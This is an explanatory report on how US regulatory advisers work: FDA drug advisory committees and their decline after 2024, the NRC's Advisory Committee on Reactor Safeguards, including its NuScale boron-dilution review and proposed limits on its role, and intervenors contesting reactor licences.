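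The share had fallen before, from 52 percent in 1999 to 24 percent between 2000 and mid-2006. In 2007, after the withdrawal of Vioxx, Congress required the FDA either to refer each drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to summarize its reasons for not doing so. The high figures of 2010 and 2011 followed that law. But a written summary is much less work than a meeting, and the agency increasingly chose the summary. Daval's team complained that the agency gave only broad reasons, and wanted it to publish criteria for deciding which drugs to refer. Carome, writing for Public Citizen, wanted Congress to limit the agency's discretion.

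*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on FDA decisions, interprets the decline in meetings as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it asks for outside advice. That may be right, but the motive can't be determined from the counts alone. Meetings take a lot of work, and the FDA may have needed less help with the drugs it was reviewing.

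### Who speaks when nobody funds the critics

Outside critics have their best chance of being heard during a meeting's open public hearing. In a study published in November 2025, Leah Rand and colleagues examined the records of 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023 at which a committee voted on a new drug or a new use, and found 1,481 testimonies from 1,217 people. HealthDay (2025) reports that 82 percent of the testimonies supported approval, 11 percent opposed it and 7 percent were neutral. On average, between seven and eight testimonies per meeting supported approval and about one opposed it.

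Patients and their families gave 48 percent of the testimonies. Among those who had experience with the drug, 99 percent wanted the FDA to approve it, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. Many had taken it in a clinical trial. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), Rand asked whether there were patients with bad experiences whom the committees never heard from. The drugs very likely disappointed more than one patient in a hundred, but someone who stopped taking a drug because of its side effects has little reason to travel to Maryland to testify, and no company has a reason to pay for the trip.

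Rand explained that most patients cannot afford to attend a meeting in person, so the drug's maker often flies them in. According to PharmaVoice, speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43 percent of the testimonies, and travel and lodging accounted for more than a third of those conflicts. Conflicts may be more common than this, because the FDA does not require speakers to disclose them. Paying for travel doesn't make a patient's account false, but it does affect which patients the committee meets.

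Most of the opposition came from what the researchers called public health advocates, who spoke for groups such as Public Citizen that do not focus on a particular disease. They gave 13 percent of the testimonies and opposed approval in 72 percent of those, which accounts for roughly 140 of the 160 or so opposing testimonies in nine years. Without a few nonprofits that cover their own costs, the committees would have heard almost no criticism from the public.

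Zhang and colleagues found no association between public statements and disagreement between the FDA and its committees. That result is consistent with speakers influencing both the committees and the agency, or neither. The study did not measure whether speakers changed any votes.

### The near-halt of 2025

Advisory committee meetings fell under the second Trump administration, from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, Lawrence reports. There were 29 in 2023. These counts cover the whole agency, including meetings on vaccines and general questions. Kanter found that drug-related meetings fell by 72 percent.

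The FDA cancelled a meeting on flu vaccines in February 2025. In April the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organize committee meetings. A cancer committee still met in May to consider four drugs, but a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the relevant diseases. An agency insider called the result "absolute chaos" in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

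In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency "would like to get away" from meetings on individual drugs. He called them redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". The agency had started to publish its letters telling companies why it had not approved their products, and Tidmarsh thought these gave the public the same view of its reasoning. He wanted to keep committees for broader questions, such as which outcomes a trial in muscular dystrophy should measure. He later appeared to soften these remarks, and he left the FDA within two months. But in March 2026 another senior official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called the committees costly and slow and complained that members "do not do their homework".

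A health department spokesman maintained that industry had complained about the expense of committee meetings, and that complaint has some substance. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness, spent millions of dollars on consultants, mock meetings and other preparations after the FDA told it in July 2025 to expect a meeting. But the company was angry because the agency cancelled the meeting in August and rejected the drug in October. Several other companies publicly asked for meetings, and a spokesperson for the drug industry's trade association called the committees "an important resource".

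The claim that rejection letters make advisory committees redundant is weaker. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that a committee gives advice before the agency decides, while a rejection letter explains the decision afterward. The letter also contains only the FDA's view. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch told KFF Health News that outsiders on a committee may ask something that neither the company nor the agency had thought of. Robert Califf, who had wanted fewer votes when he was commissioner, said the meetings were extremely useful to FDA staff. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug center after Tidmarsh, argued that open meetings were most needed when political leaders might interfere.

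The FDA also went against a larger share of the votes held in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven drug votes that year and three departures, or 43 percent, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after unfavorable votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a favorable one. The Jefferies count is narrow, with only five meetings for 2020, when Daval's team found 18. Seven votes are also too few to prove much. If the underlying rate were still 16 percent, there would be about a 9 percent chance of at least three departures in seven votes.

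### Expert panels in place of committees

While committee meetings dwindled, the commissioner, Marty Makary, convened "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. (In 2022, before taking office, Makary had called the FDA's bypassing of its vaccine committee a "slap in the face to science.") Panel members appeared once, gave short talks and did not vote or debate questions from the agency. Daval and Kesselheim, who argue against the panels, say the FDA did not screen members for conflicts of interest beforehand (Craven, 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*).

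Daval and Kesselheim's case rests on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires an agency that seeks advice from an outside group to announce the meeting, open it to the public and publish the documents. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the act covers a group only if the agency asks for its advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA says on its web pages for the panels that individual members may offer recommendations, and they suspect that the agency chose this wording to stay outside the act.

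Daval and Kesselheim think a court might treat the panels as advisory committees, because they look like them and the FDA has used them that way. When the agency asked companies to remove the strongest warnings from hormone therapies, Makary said the change was "based on" the July 2025 panel. But the panelists had not answered any common question, which helps the FDA under the 1993 ruling. Their other argument does not depend on whether the panels count as advisory committees. A separate law requires the FDA's drug committees to meet regularly, so the agency cannot simply stop convening them.

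Kanter told Craven that FDA-watchers generally believed the panels were unlawful, but she doubted that anyone had enough at stake to sue. Even a successful lawsuit might lead only to better notice and conflict checks, and the agency could keep choosing panelists who already agreed with it.

### A partial return in 2026

The FDA scheduled a meeting of its cancer advisers for April 30, 2026, to consider two AstraZeneca drugs. It would be the first advisory committee meeting on a drug application in nine months, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). The vaccine committee had met twice in that time to choose strains for seasonal vaccines. One consultant called the April meeting a restart only "in a narrow sense", because the agency's leaders still seemed skeptical of committees and the agency had few outside experts to call on.

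More votes followed in the summer. For several of them, the agency or its staff had already taken a public position.

| Date | Product | What the FDA or its staff had done | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 | Moderna's flu vaccine, ages 50 to 64 | The FDA at first refused to review it; staff then stressed gaps in the data | 9–0 in favor |
| July 23 | The peptides BPC-157 and KPV | Staff advised against them | 8–6 in favor, one abstention |
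| July 29 | Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | The FDA rejected it in 2025 after cancelling a committee meeting | 9–3 against |
| July 30 | Replimune's melanoma drug | The FDA rejected it twice | 10–3 in favor |

The Moderna vote is the clearest sign that committees do not just repeat what FDA staff tell them. Two days before the vote, the staff's documents highlighted shortcomings in the evidence (Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). The members unanimously found that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and one called the data "very convincing" (Alvarado (2026), in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

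The peptide votes also went against the staff, which Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, calls highly unusual. *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides to a drug compounding* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the committee had narrowly backed six peptides by the end of the two-day meeting. The votes concerned a list of ingredients that specialized pharmacies may use to make medicines for individual patients, not drug approvals. The health secretary had supported wider access, and some members promoted such products, so the committee's independence from the staff did not mean it was independent of the agency's political leaders. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to handle.

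The effect of cancelling a meeting is hard to judge afterwards, as the case of Capricor's therapy shows. A public discussion in 2025 might have spared the company and patients a year of argument, but when the committee finally met, it agreed with the FDA that the company had not proved its case (Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). Replimune's drug is a better test of the advisers' influence, because they supported a product that the FDA had twice turned down. If the FDA reversed itself after such a vote, that would be stronger evidence of influence than another case of agreement, though new leaders or new data could also explain the change.

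Advisory committees were still meeting in September 2026, when advisers backed Grail's blood test for many cancers but warned that it should not replace recommended screening (Kelly (2026), in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*). Gardner (2026) reported on December 1, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of the president's term. Leadership turnover matters a good deal to the committees. The drug center had five directors in 2025, and according to FDA officials, three of them favored advisory committees and two did not.

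## What does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards add to the staff's review?

Since 1957, federal law has required the ACRS to review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant, and to report in public. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, therefore cannot avoid awkward advice about a new reactor by not asking for it, as the FDA can with a drug. Congress wrote the requirement after the NRC's predecessor withheld an unwelcome ACRS report and approved the reactor anyway.

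### The Michigan reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1947 it set up a panel of scientists to judge reactor hazards. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the panel for six years, later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1953 the AEC merged it with a panel that advised on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC could keep the new committee's reports private.

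The ACRS faced its first serious test in January 1956, when a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison applied to build a sodium-cooled fast breeder reactor in Michigan. The committee told the AEC privately that there was "insufficient information" to assure it that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It doubted that the utilities could settle the matter on schedule, and advised the AEC to gather more data from experimental reactors. This history comes from *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), a Columbia University report co-written by Meserve, a former NRC chairman.

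Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's commissioners, told the congressional committee that oversaw the agency about the report. When the committee asked for a copy, the AEC insisted that it be kept confidential, and the members refused. The AEC also declined to give the report to Michigan's governor. In August 1956 it voted three to one to issue a conditional construction permit, with Murray dissenting. The utilities still had to resolve the safety questions before they could get an operating license. In principle this protected the public, but refusing a license is much harder once a company has paid for the reactor. Labor unions challenged the permit but failed to stop construction.

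Congress then considered whether to make the committee permanent and its reports public. The AEC argued that members would be less candid if the public could read their advice. Congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings for that reason. The head of General Electric's atomic business favored publishing the reports. Hubert Yount, an executive at the insurer Liberty Mutual, worried that public controversy would discourage people from serving, but he still supported a strong, impartial committee. Insurers had money at stake because Congress was also designing a system to cover the cost of nuclear accidents. Congress put the ACRS provisions into the 1957 law that created this system, and the law allowed up to 15 members with four-year terms.

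The requirement soon proved too broad, because the AEC read it as covering every amendment to a permit or license, however minor. In 1962 Congress required review of an amendment only when the commission thought it advisable. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, had proposed going further and letting the ACRS, rather than the AEC, decide which applications the committee would review, because the committee was supposed to be a check on the staff. Congress did not take up the idea, but it is central to the dispute over the committee today.

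### From the draft evaluation to the written reply

The NRC's staff examine a reactor application and write a draft safety evaluation. Subcommittees of the ACRS question the staff and the applicant about particular topics, sometimes before the draft is ready. The full committee, which meets about ten times a year, then discusses the draft and sends the commissioners a letter with its conclusions. If the letter recommends any action, the staff publish a response explaining what they will change or why they see no need to. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement. The staff then issue a final evaluation. The application still has to pass an environmental review and, in some cases, hearings before the commission can grant it.

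The committee's members are outside experts who work for the government part-time, for at most 130 days a year. According to Bowen and colleagues, the staff mostly check whether each part of an application complies with the rules, while the committee looks at the plant as a whole. Looking at the whole plant matters for accidents in which several systems each work as intended but together produce something dangerous.

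The committee also has more control over its agenda than FDA advisers, who vote on the agency's questions. The ACRS picks the issues it considers most important, even when they span several chapters of the staff's evaluation. Under a regulation quoted by the NRC, it could also start reviews of general safety questions "on its own initiative".

The NRC staff routinely replies to the committee's letters. The NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* lists each letter beside the date of any response, and the staff answered several important letters in three to six weeks. The FDA's letter to the chair of its aducanumab committee, by contrast, came on the day the agency approved the drug.

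The committee does most of this work in public. Over four recent fiscal years, 55 percent of ACRS meetings were fully open, and another 38 percent had an open part followed by a closed session on companies' confidential information. In those closed sessions, the committee can examine material that an outside critic would not see. But it is independent mainly of the staff and the applicant, because the NRC pays its members and has authority over who serves.

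### NuScale and the boron problem

In December 2016 NuScale Power applied for certification of a small reactor that would produce 50 megawatts of electricity. Certification approves a design, which a utility can then use when applying to build a plant at a particular site. By 2020 the ACRS had discussed NuScale at 40 full committee and subcommittee meetings and written 27 reports about it. The most important report concerned a way the reactor might start up again after an emergency shutdown.

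A reactor is critical when the neutrons from each splitting atom cause, on average, one more atom to split, so that the chain reaction sustains itself. Operators stop the reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. In reactors like NuScale's, the cooling water also contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons too. The boron is especially useful after a shutdown, because the water becomes denser as it cools and slows neutrons better, which makes the reaction easier to restart. If the water around the fuel loses too much boron, the core can become critical again, particularly if a control rod has stuck.

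NuScale's design moves water through the core without pumps. Hot water rises from the core through a central channel, the riser, and gives up its heat to the steam generators. It then sinks through the space around the riser, called the downcomer, and re-enters the core from below. In some emergencies, valves open and release steam into a steel containment vessel that surrounds the reactor. The steam condenses on the vessel's cold wall, and the water flows back into the reactor to keep the fuel covered.

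This arrangement also distills the water. When the water in the core boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into nearly pure water. That water collects in the downcomer while the water in the core becomes richer in boron. The reactor stays shut down as long as the two do not mix too fast, but if something pushes a large amount of the diluted water into the core, the chain reaction could restart abruptly. Engineers call this a reactivity insertion accident, and a severe one can damage the fuel. Operators might cause one by adding water to bring the reactor back to normal.

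Engineers already knew that water without boron could be dangerous. A NuScale filing refers to an older NRC safety issue, in which such water restarts the core of a larger reactor after a small leak. The ACRS drew attention to how the problem could arise in the downcomer of NuScale's design. NuScale then wrote an internal report in February 2020 on what had gone wrong. According to an NRC reply to a staff engineer who disagreed with the review, one apparent cause was that the company had not properly followed up its own ranking of the physical effects that matter in an accident.

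That engineer was Shanlai Lu, who wrote *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (2020) to support a formal dissent. Lu wrote that NuScale had changed its emergency cooling system to address the committee's comments, but disagreed with the staff's approval of those changes. One objection was that NuScale had not analyzed what would happen if operators used the reactor's normal water-supply system after the emergency valves opened. Another concerned water sloshing between the riser and the downcomer at low pressure, as it can between the two arms of a U-shaped tube.

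The committee was not satisfied either, and wrote to the staff that it could not "reach a final conclusion on the safety of the NuScale design" until someone had resolved the problem. Ho Nieh, then head of the NRC's reactor office and now the agency's chairman, replied in *NuScale Area of Focus* (Nieh, 2020) only that the staff "acknowledges the ACRS's viewpoint" and looked forward to further discussion. An agency can meet a duty to respond with an answer like this without addressing the objection.

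By the end of July the committee had moved some way toward the staff. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) completed its review of the application. It found reasonable assurance that the reactor would not pose an undue risk and recommended that the staff issue their final evaluation, but it listed several unfinished items that might be significant for safety. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* quotes the committee's request to look again at three of them:

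- whether tests had shown that the emergency cooling valves would work;
- how operators could recover from an accident without sending diluted water into the core;
- the updated estimate of the risk of serious accidents.

The staff answered on August 25 and finished their review the same month. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reported that significant safety questions remained. In November the ACRS (2020) sent the staff another letter about their answer on boron.

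NuScale returned in 2022 with the US460, a more powerful version that would produce 77 megawatts. This time the committee found that the company had changed the design to deal with boron dilution and the return to criticality. NuScale had also supplied a summary of its tests on certain valves. In May 2025 the committee recommended approval, and the NRC granted it that month, two months ahead of schedule.

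The NuScale record is better evidence of influence than the FDA's agreement rates, because it shows the committee raising a specific problem and the company changing its design in response. The account of that response even comes from an engineer who thought the changes were inadequate. The staff might still have caught the problem without the committee, since Lu evidently understood it well. The committee's objections did not stop the first design from passing, but they left a public list of unfinished work that the committee could check when the company came back.

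### What other reviews changed

The committee's early work led to some basic safety measures. In 1959 it reviewed a plant at Piqua, Ohio, to be cooled by an organic liquid, and would not accept the project unless the applicant installed a more substantial containment system, which the applicant agreed to do. In a 1964 review, its concern that an accident could eject a control rod from the core led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors. In a review two years later, it reported that the industry had paid too little attention to emergency planning, and the regulator eventually set minimum requirements for every plant.

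Recent reviews of established technology have produced fewer changes. Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location before a company commits to building there. The committee recommended action on only one, for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. It wanted the staff to be clearer about the danger from explosions in transport accidents on the nearby river, and the staff asked the applicant for more analysis. The other five reviews may still have reassured the public.

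The committee can also give outside critics a technical hearing. When it reviewed Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, it considered concerns from an academic at Duke University, examined one in detail, and concluded that the company's figures were conservative enough. In September 2025 it held a public meeting on the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed in 2022. Local people phoned in with their worries, and members discussed cracks in the steam generator tubes. The committee found the restart plan sound but warned that conditions specific to Palisades might have increased the cracking. It advised the staff on how to deal with this and promised to follow the plant's first period of operation. An FDA committee has no such continuing role unless the agency calls it back.

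For fiscal 2023, the ACRS reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85 percent of its recommendations, and the rest in part. This is the committee's own count, and it includes promises as well as completed changes and gives a minor clarification the same weight as a new safety system. Some recommendations may also have matched what the staff already planned to do. Even so, adopting a recommendation usually means changing something, so the figure is better evidence of influence than the FDA's rate of agreement with votes to approve a drug.

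### How much time and money the reviews take

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, calls the committee's reviews "lengthy" and often redundant. To test whether the reviews are lengthy, Bowen and colleagues measured how long the committee took to report after the staff finished their draft evaluation. They compared this with the total time from acceptance of an application to the final permit or license.

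| Type of approval | Number | Staff draft to ACRS report | Total time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits | 6 | 2.4 months | 45 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licenses to build and operate | 8 | 2.5 months | 85 months | 2.9% |
| Construction permit, Hermes | 1 | 3.1 months | about 24 months | 12.7% |
| Construction permit, Hermes 2 | 1 | 1.4 months | about 14 months | 9.8% |

The committee's review took an average of about 11 percent of the total time for the two construction permits, both for reactors designed by Kairos Power. That average is the top of the report's headline range of 3 to 11 percent. Grand Gulf was an outlier at 16 to 24 percent, depending on how much of the staff's follow-up work one attributes to the committee's review.

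The committee's share of the total review time depends heavily on how long the rest of the process takes. The committee reviewed Hermes 2 faster than the average combined license, but its share of the total was more than three times as large. Some combined licenses also took longer because of the applicants' own decisions. At North Anna in Virginia, the utility switched to a different reactor design and later switched back, which lengthened the review and reduced the committee's share. As the NRC speeds up its own work, a committee review of the same length will take up a larger share of the schedule.

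The measured interval also leaves out the time that applicants and NRC staff spent preparing for meetings and answering questions, as well as any subcommittee meetings held before the draft was ready. There could be many of these meetings; the South Texas project had as many as 22. On the other hand, the staff may have used some of the waiting time to finish their own work. They often took just as long to issue the final evaluation when the committee had recommended nothing. Bowen and colleagues add that delays may be shorter today than in older cases because the committee has become more efficient.

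The committee cost $5.4 million to run in fiscal 2023. It had 12 members and the equivalent of 23 full-time federal employees, who accounted for 73 percent of the cost. The members received 15 percent, an average of about $70,000 each. Over the four fiscal years the researchers examined, the yearly average cost per report ranged from $183,000 to $245,000. This is a rough guide, because a short technical review counts the same as a review of a whole reactor design. The NRC does not publish what each review costs. The costs to applicants and staff are also unknown, and Bowen and colleagues think they could exceed the committee's own budget.

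The direct cost of the committee's review is small for an industry that builds nuclear plants, and the delay is usually modest. The stronger complaint is that the review is redundant, because even a cheap review is wasteful if nobody expects it to find anything.

### Who should decide what the committee reviews?

In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the "minimum necessary" to meet its legal obligations. The committee's reviews of permits and licenses were to focus on "truly novel and noteworthy" issues. The order did not specify who would decide which issues qualify. On its web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the NRC interprets the legal minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards.

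The NRC began to apply the order before it changed its rules. It had long sent the committee every application to extend a reactor's license, although the law did not require this. After the order, it exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois, citing the order. Bowen and colleagues object to an agency repeatedly excusing itself from its own regulations. But they agree that most renewals no longer need an automatic review, since the process is well established and the NRC had approved 89 renewals by July 2025.

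Reviews of new reactors have become narrower too. In October 2026 the staff completed their evaluation of four gas-cooled reactors that a company wants to build in Texas. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) states that the ACRS reviewed the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics" in the plant's safety case. This is a sensible way to use part-time experts if someone can identify those topics in advance. NuScale's emergency cooling system was plainly novel, but the boron problem in the downcomer received proper attention only after years of review.

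In November 2026 the NRC issued a direct final rule to make the narrower role permanent. Such a rule takes effect without a further decision unless the agency receives significant objections. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, gives December 17 as the deadline for comments and February 1, 2027, as the effective date. The NRC expects 85 license renewals, and the rule ends the committee's automatic review of them. The commission could still ask the committee for advice on an unusual one.

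The NRC estimates that this will save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal, or about 7,400 hours and $2 million in all. It expects to save nearly ten times as many hours, 73,100, by no longer having the committee review the agency's safety research every three years. Most of the estimated time savings therefore have little to do with how quickly a company gets a license.

The rule also stops the committee from starting general safety reviews without the commission's approval and puts off-site emergency planning outside its scope. Under those limits, the committee would find it hard to repeat its 1966 work on emergency planning, which led to national requirements. Gayed writes that the rule also targets the committee's existing power to make the commission respond within 90 days to a recommendation for a new regulation.

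The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, which he called "reflective of our mission" in the announcement reprinted by Newsroom America. His support suggests that the committee accepts a smaller workload. It had already shortened its procedure for license renewals, cutting the time that applicants and staff spent with it by two-thirds.

The rule leaves the 1957 requirement in place, because only Congress can remove it. Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in July 2026 to do so. Under the bill, the committee would review a license application only if the NRC asked it to. The committee could still suggest safety issues for the NRC to refer to it, but the NRC could refuse. Her office's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* argues that the NRC now has the expertise it lacked in 1957, and that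 compulsory reviews of familiar designs could delay the committee's work on new ones.

Of the six nuclear bills a House subcommittee considered together, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act caused the sharpest disagreement, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* from Rep. Scott Peters's office. Democrats objected to the bill's limits on independent review (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill at the start of September and sent it to the full House (Rep. Diana Harshbarger's office, *Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee*, 2026).

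Bowen and colleagues also want to end compulsory reviews, but they would let the ACRS choose which applications to examine. The NRC proposed this to Congress in 1975, a year after the AEC had asked for its commissioners to make the choice. Congress adopted neither plan. Bowen and colleagues' first argument is that the commissioners know less about reactor engineering than the committee does, so the commissioners would rely on advice from the staff. Some of the staff might prefer that nobody examine their work in public.

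Their other argument concerns political pressure. The Trump administration has fired an NRC commissioner without cause, and commissioners have told Congress that they worry about further dismissals. An administration official also reportedly told the agency to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Department of Energy had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark to Congress and said he had pushed back. Commissioners in that position may find it easier to skip a review than to defend a critical report.

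Letting the committee choose what to review also has a weakness, since experts may be reluctant to give up work they consider important. But the committee's record on license renewals suggests that it can restrain itself, and an unnecessary review adds a few months at most. If the commissioners wrongly skip a review, a design flaw may go unnoticed until the reactor is running. The committee should therefore decide whether to review a new type of reactor, while routine renewals can safely do without an automatic review.

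The executive order makes the bill more consequential than its supporters suggest. The order limits the committee to the minimum the law requires, which currently includes reviewing every application for a new reactor. If Congress removed that requirement and left the order in force, the committee would review a new reactor only when the commissioners asked it to.

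## How do intervenors contest a reactor licence, and what have they changed?

The ACRS can only advise the NRC, but intervenors can make the agency rule on their objections. It usually rules against them. Intervenors have seldom forced a change in the reactor they opposed, and most of their influence has come through changes to the requirements for all reactors.

### From the notice to the appeal

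A contested case starts when the NRC accepts an application for review and announces in the Federal Register that people may request a hearing. They have 60 days to do so for the most complex applications, such as a reactor whose design the agency has not already approved. They must show standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. For a new reactor, the NRC normally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing, and a group can rely on a member who lives there.

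The request must also include at least one contention, which must state a specific issue, explain its basis, and cite supporting facts or expert opinion. The issue must fall within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding the NRC must make. The petitioner must show a genuine dispute with the applicant, usually by identifying the part of the application that is wrong or missing. A petitioner who claims only that the reactor is unsafe would fail this test, but one who claims, with a hydrologist's support, that the applicant's flood estimate ignores a particular upstream dam might pass.

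A contention normally cannot challenge the NRC's own regulations. If the regulations allow a certain dose of radiation, a group may argue that the plant would exceed it, but not that the limit is too high. Licensing boards have rejected many objections at this stage. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, an economist's study of reactor licensing, describes an extreme case in which opponents of the McGuire plant in North Carolina filed 223 issues and the board heard about a dozen.

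The applicant and the NRC's staff can each answer the petition, and the petitioner can reply. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, then rules on standing and on each contention. The board is independent of the staff. The staff often side with the applicant, so an intervenor may face two sets of lawyers and experts.

If the board admits a contention, the parties disclose relevant documents. The applicant may ask the board to dismiss the contention without a hearing, for example because it has corrected the application. If the board does not dismiss it, the parties file written testimony, the board questions the witnesses, and the applicant has to prove that it meets the requirements. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. But according to NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the board's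 decision normally takes effect at once, so the agency can issue the licence during the appeal.

### A contention about electricity demand

In 1972 the utility Niagara Mohawk applied to build a second reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York, and the Environmental Defense Fund intervened. The group argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, required the AEC to ask whether customers would need the power. It also wanted the agency to consider whether energy conservation could reduce that need.

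The intervenors supported this contention with an econometric study, a statistical forecast of how much electricity the utility's customers would use, rather than with evidence about reactor engineering. The licensing board heard the evidence and then ruled that conservation was not a legitimate issue. The AEC reversed that ruling because it expected that a court would otherwise do so. The board then had to consider demand forecasts and alternatives to the plant, but it still sided with Niagara Mohawk. It reasoned that if demand fell short, the utility could use the new reactor to replace older, less efficient plants.

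Shortly after winning the case against the intervenors, Niagara Mohawk postponed construction by a year. Cohen's article attributes the delay to an unexpected drop in demand, but the doctoral thesis behind it, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (Cohen, 1979), credits the intervenors' study. On either account, the intervenors had raised a reasonable doubt about the forecast. They also affected later applications, because from 1974 the agency's environmental reviews took energy conservation into account.

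Another group could not use much of its evidence because it had no lawyer. The Carolina Environmental Study Group opposed Duke Power's Catawba plant and agreed to a faster hearing, in which it would submit all its material in writing at once. It asked the board to take official notice of journal articles about the effects of radiation. A board may take official notice only of generally accepted facts, and this one refused, so the group could not present any of the research it had collected. The board said it had warned the group about proceeding without a lawyer.

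### The emergency core cooling hearings

The Catawba group also challenged the plant's emergency core cooling system, which is supposed to keep the fuel from overheating if the reactor loses its normal cooling water. The board rejected that challenge too, although it and the staff had their own worries about the system. Intervenors had raised similar objections at many other plants, and the AEC had responded by moving the question into a rulemaking, which sets requirements for all plants instead of deciding one license.

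The accident at issue begins when a large cooling pipe breaks. Because the water in the reactor is under high pressure, much of it would flash into steam and escape within seconds. The chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would continue to heat the fuel. At first this heat would be about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power, or around 200 megawatts in a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat.

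The fuel sits inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. At high temperatures the cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. Emergency cooling water has to reach the core before the fuel melts or the tubes become so brittle that the water shatters them. Nobody had tested this in a full-sized reactor, so manufacturers relied on computer models to show that the water would arrive in time.

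In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up of a reactor that used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Steam drove most of the emergency water out through a broken pipe before it could cool the core. The AEC maintained that the mock-up was too small and too unlike a real reactor to predict how one would behave. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that required companies to show by calculation that the fuel cladding would stay below 2,300°F.

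The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the evidence was far too thin and called for a halt to new operating licenses. When the AEC opened hearings on the interim criteria in January 1972, the group joined the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about 60 organizations. The hearings took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, and Daniel Ford, an economist with the Union of Concerned Scientists, questioned witnesses from the AEC and the reactor manufacturers. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, helped prepare the technical case.

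The coalition's best evidence came from inside the government. Internal documents showed that two members of the AEC's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had objected before the agency adopted the interim criteria. They thought nobody understood the cooling systems well enough to rely on them for licensing. Researchers at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory also had doubts. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied how fuel behaves in an accident, testified that overheated tubes could swell and obstruct the flow of water between them. Under questioning, he named other government researchers who shared his reservations about the criteria.

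The questioning also left the AEC in an awkward position. If the Idaho mock-up was too crude to show that the cooling systems would fail, the agency had no comparable experiment to show that they would work. It had to defend computer models that some of the government's own specialists distrusted.

The AEC issued its final criteria in December 1973, lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F. The interim criteria had required the water to arrive before the cladding became too brittle, but hadn't defined how brittle that was. The final criteria allowed the reaction with steam to consume no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. They also prescribed in much more detail how companies had to model the accident. For a break in an inlet pipe, for instance, companies had to assume that the emergency water injected in the first phase would be lost.

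According to Cohen, the regulator had ordered only two major retrofits, or changes to plants already built or licensed, by 1978. One came from the emergency cooling requirements. Consolidated Edison shut down its Indian Point 1 reactor, which had run for years, rather than pay for a new cooling system. The other retrofit was for fire protection, after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

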